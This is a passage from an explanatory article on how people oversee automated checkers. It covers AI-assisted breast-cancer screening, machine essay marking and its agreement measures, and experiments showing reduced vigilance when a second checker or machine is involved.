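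The radiologists also used their own judgment. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 189 of the first 490 women in the riskiest 1%, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Lång and colleagues conclude from the unchanged false-positive rate that the AI caused no harmful automation bias, but false positives only reveal commission errors. If radiologists had read low-scoring mammograms carelessly, the missed cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers, so the final results are more reassuring on this point than the early ones.

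These results may not hold everywhere, because all 16 radiologists worked at one centre and 14 had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues also warn that people may come to rely on the AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe. During the trial, however, the AI group's advantage grew. It was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% overall, which implies that it was over 50% among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI, but the later group was small enough for chance to have played a large part.

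### Marking essays and exams

Examination bodies also use two markers for some essays, and a program can replace one or both of them. A screening service can use biopsies to check whether its readers were right, but examination bodies have no equivalent check for marks. They usually judge a program by how closely its marks match those given by people.

ETS, the American company that runs the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, has used two rules for combining a person's essay score with one from its e-rater program. For some years, e-rater's score was used only as a check. If it was within half a point of the human score on a six-point scale, the human score stood, and otherwise a second person marked the essay. Under a later rule, the candidate gets the average of the two scores if they agree closely. If they don't, a second person marks the essay and the candidate gets the average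 of the two human scores.

The choice between checking and averaging matters if the program favours some writers. Suppose it scores one group of candidates 0.4 points too high, and the human markers are fair. If the program only checks the human score, these candidates usually gain nothing, because 0.4 is within the permitted half point. If the two scores are averaged, they gain 0.2 points. ETS researchers found in 2012 that e-rater gave essays from mainland China higher scores than human markers did.

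Both rules bring in another marker only when the person and the program disagree, so neither can catch an error that the two share. But both rules keep the two judgements separate. The marker chooses a score without seeing the machine's, whereas radiologists using CAD could see its marks before making their final decision.

In a third scheme, the program marks every answer and people check some of the results. Texas adopted a version of this for written answers in its school tests in the 2023–24 school year. About a quarter of the answers also go to people, including those for which the program gives low confidence scores. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary markers, down from about 6,000 the year before.

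People who check a sample of a machine's work can still miss a fault. In 2025, a technical fault caused a machine to give the wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts school tests. People were rereading about a tenth of the machine-marked essays, which should have included roughly 140 of the faulty ones if the sample was random. But a teacher raised the alarm after reading her pupils' results. The wrong scores may have looked like ordinary disagreements between markers, which are too common for anyone to investigate each one.

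England has been more cautious. Its exams regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work would break its rules, though exam boards could explore other uses, such as checking the quality of human marking.

The usual measure of agreement between markers is quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two scores}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

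Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Simpler measures can make a program look better than it is. If people give 90% of essays a 3, 4 or 5, a program that gives every essay a 4 will be within one point of them 90% of the time, but its kappa will be 0. ETS researchers have recommended that the kappa between a program and a person be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two people.

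Programs passed that test long ago. In a 2012 competition with eight sets of American school essays, the winning program reached an average kappa of 0.81 with the final marks, while two human markers reached about 0.75 with each other. The final mark usually drew on both human markers, which made it steadier than either marker's own score and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher kappa does not show that the program marked better than people.

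High agreement on ordinary essays is also weak evidence of how well a program marks unusual ones. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program called Babel that generates grammatical nonsense full of long words. Marking programs gave its essays high scores. ETS later developed a filter to detect such essays. Under either of the GRE rules, a nonsense essay should still fail, because the human marker would give it a very low score and the disagreement would bring in a second person. If a program marks alone, the essay succeeds unless the program flags it or it falls in the sample.

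### Does a second checker help?

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In practice, some errors may be invisible to both, and each checker may try less hard because the other is also checking. The table shows what happens if neither checker can see 10% of the errors, or if reduced effort raises each checker's miss rate from 20% to 30%.

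| Situation | Each checker misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checkers | 20% | 4% |
| 10% of errors invisible to both | 20% | 11% |
| Less effort | 30% | 9% |
| Less effort, and 10% invisible to both | 30% | 14% |

Even in the last row, two checkers together miss fewer errors than one careful person. If their misses are independent, the second checker stops helping only when each person misses about 45% of errors. But a manager who expected 4% of errors to get through would be badly wrong, and would be paying two people who each work less carefully than one would alone.

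Breast screening data allow a rough estimate of how much a second reader adds. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. In MASAI's group without AI, two readers found 5.0 cancers per 1,000, and another 1.8 appeared as interval cancers. One reader alone might therefore have found about 4.5 of the total 6.7 per 1,000, or two-thirds. An equally good and fully independent second reader would have found two-thirds of the rest, or about 1.5 per 1,000, which is more than three times the 0.44 found in the meta-analysis.

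Most of the shortfall arises because many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight. If we leave out 69% of them, as the Swiss figures suggest, one reader finds about 82% of the visible cancers, but the second finds only about 44% of those the first missed. The remaining gap may exist because some cancers are harder for every reader to find, and because the second reader in the Swedish programme can see the first reader's assessment. These figures come from different countries and decades, so the estimates are rough.

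One of CAD's better results comes from a large trial by Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, in which one reader with CAD found virtually as many cancers as two readers without it. But if a second reader adds only about 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, CAD did not have to add much to match that.

Experiments on monitoring automation give more direct evidence of reduced effort. Skitka's pairs of students did not do significantly better than students working alone, but the second student also had arithmetic to do. In a 2018 experiment, the psychologist Dietlind Cymek found that people who shared the monitoring of an automated system with a partner checked it less than people who were solely responsible for it, and that pairs did not do reliably better than individuals.

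A machine can have a similar effect when it does the first check. In 2023 Cymek and two colleagues had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half checked boards after a robot had inspected them and marked any defects it found. The pictures were blurred except where a person moved the mouse, so the researchers could record where people looked.

The robot was reliable at first but later missed some defects. People working after it found an average of 3.3 of these, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet the two groups spent about as long on the boards, inspected about as much of their area and rated their own effort about the same, so a factory that checked only whether its inspectors had covered every board would have missed the problem. The researchers suspect that people who had seen the robot succeed kept looking but paid less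 attention to what they saw.
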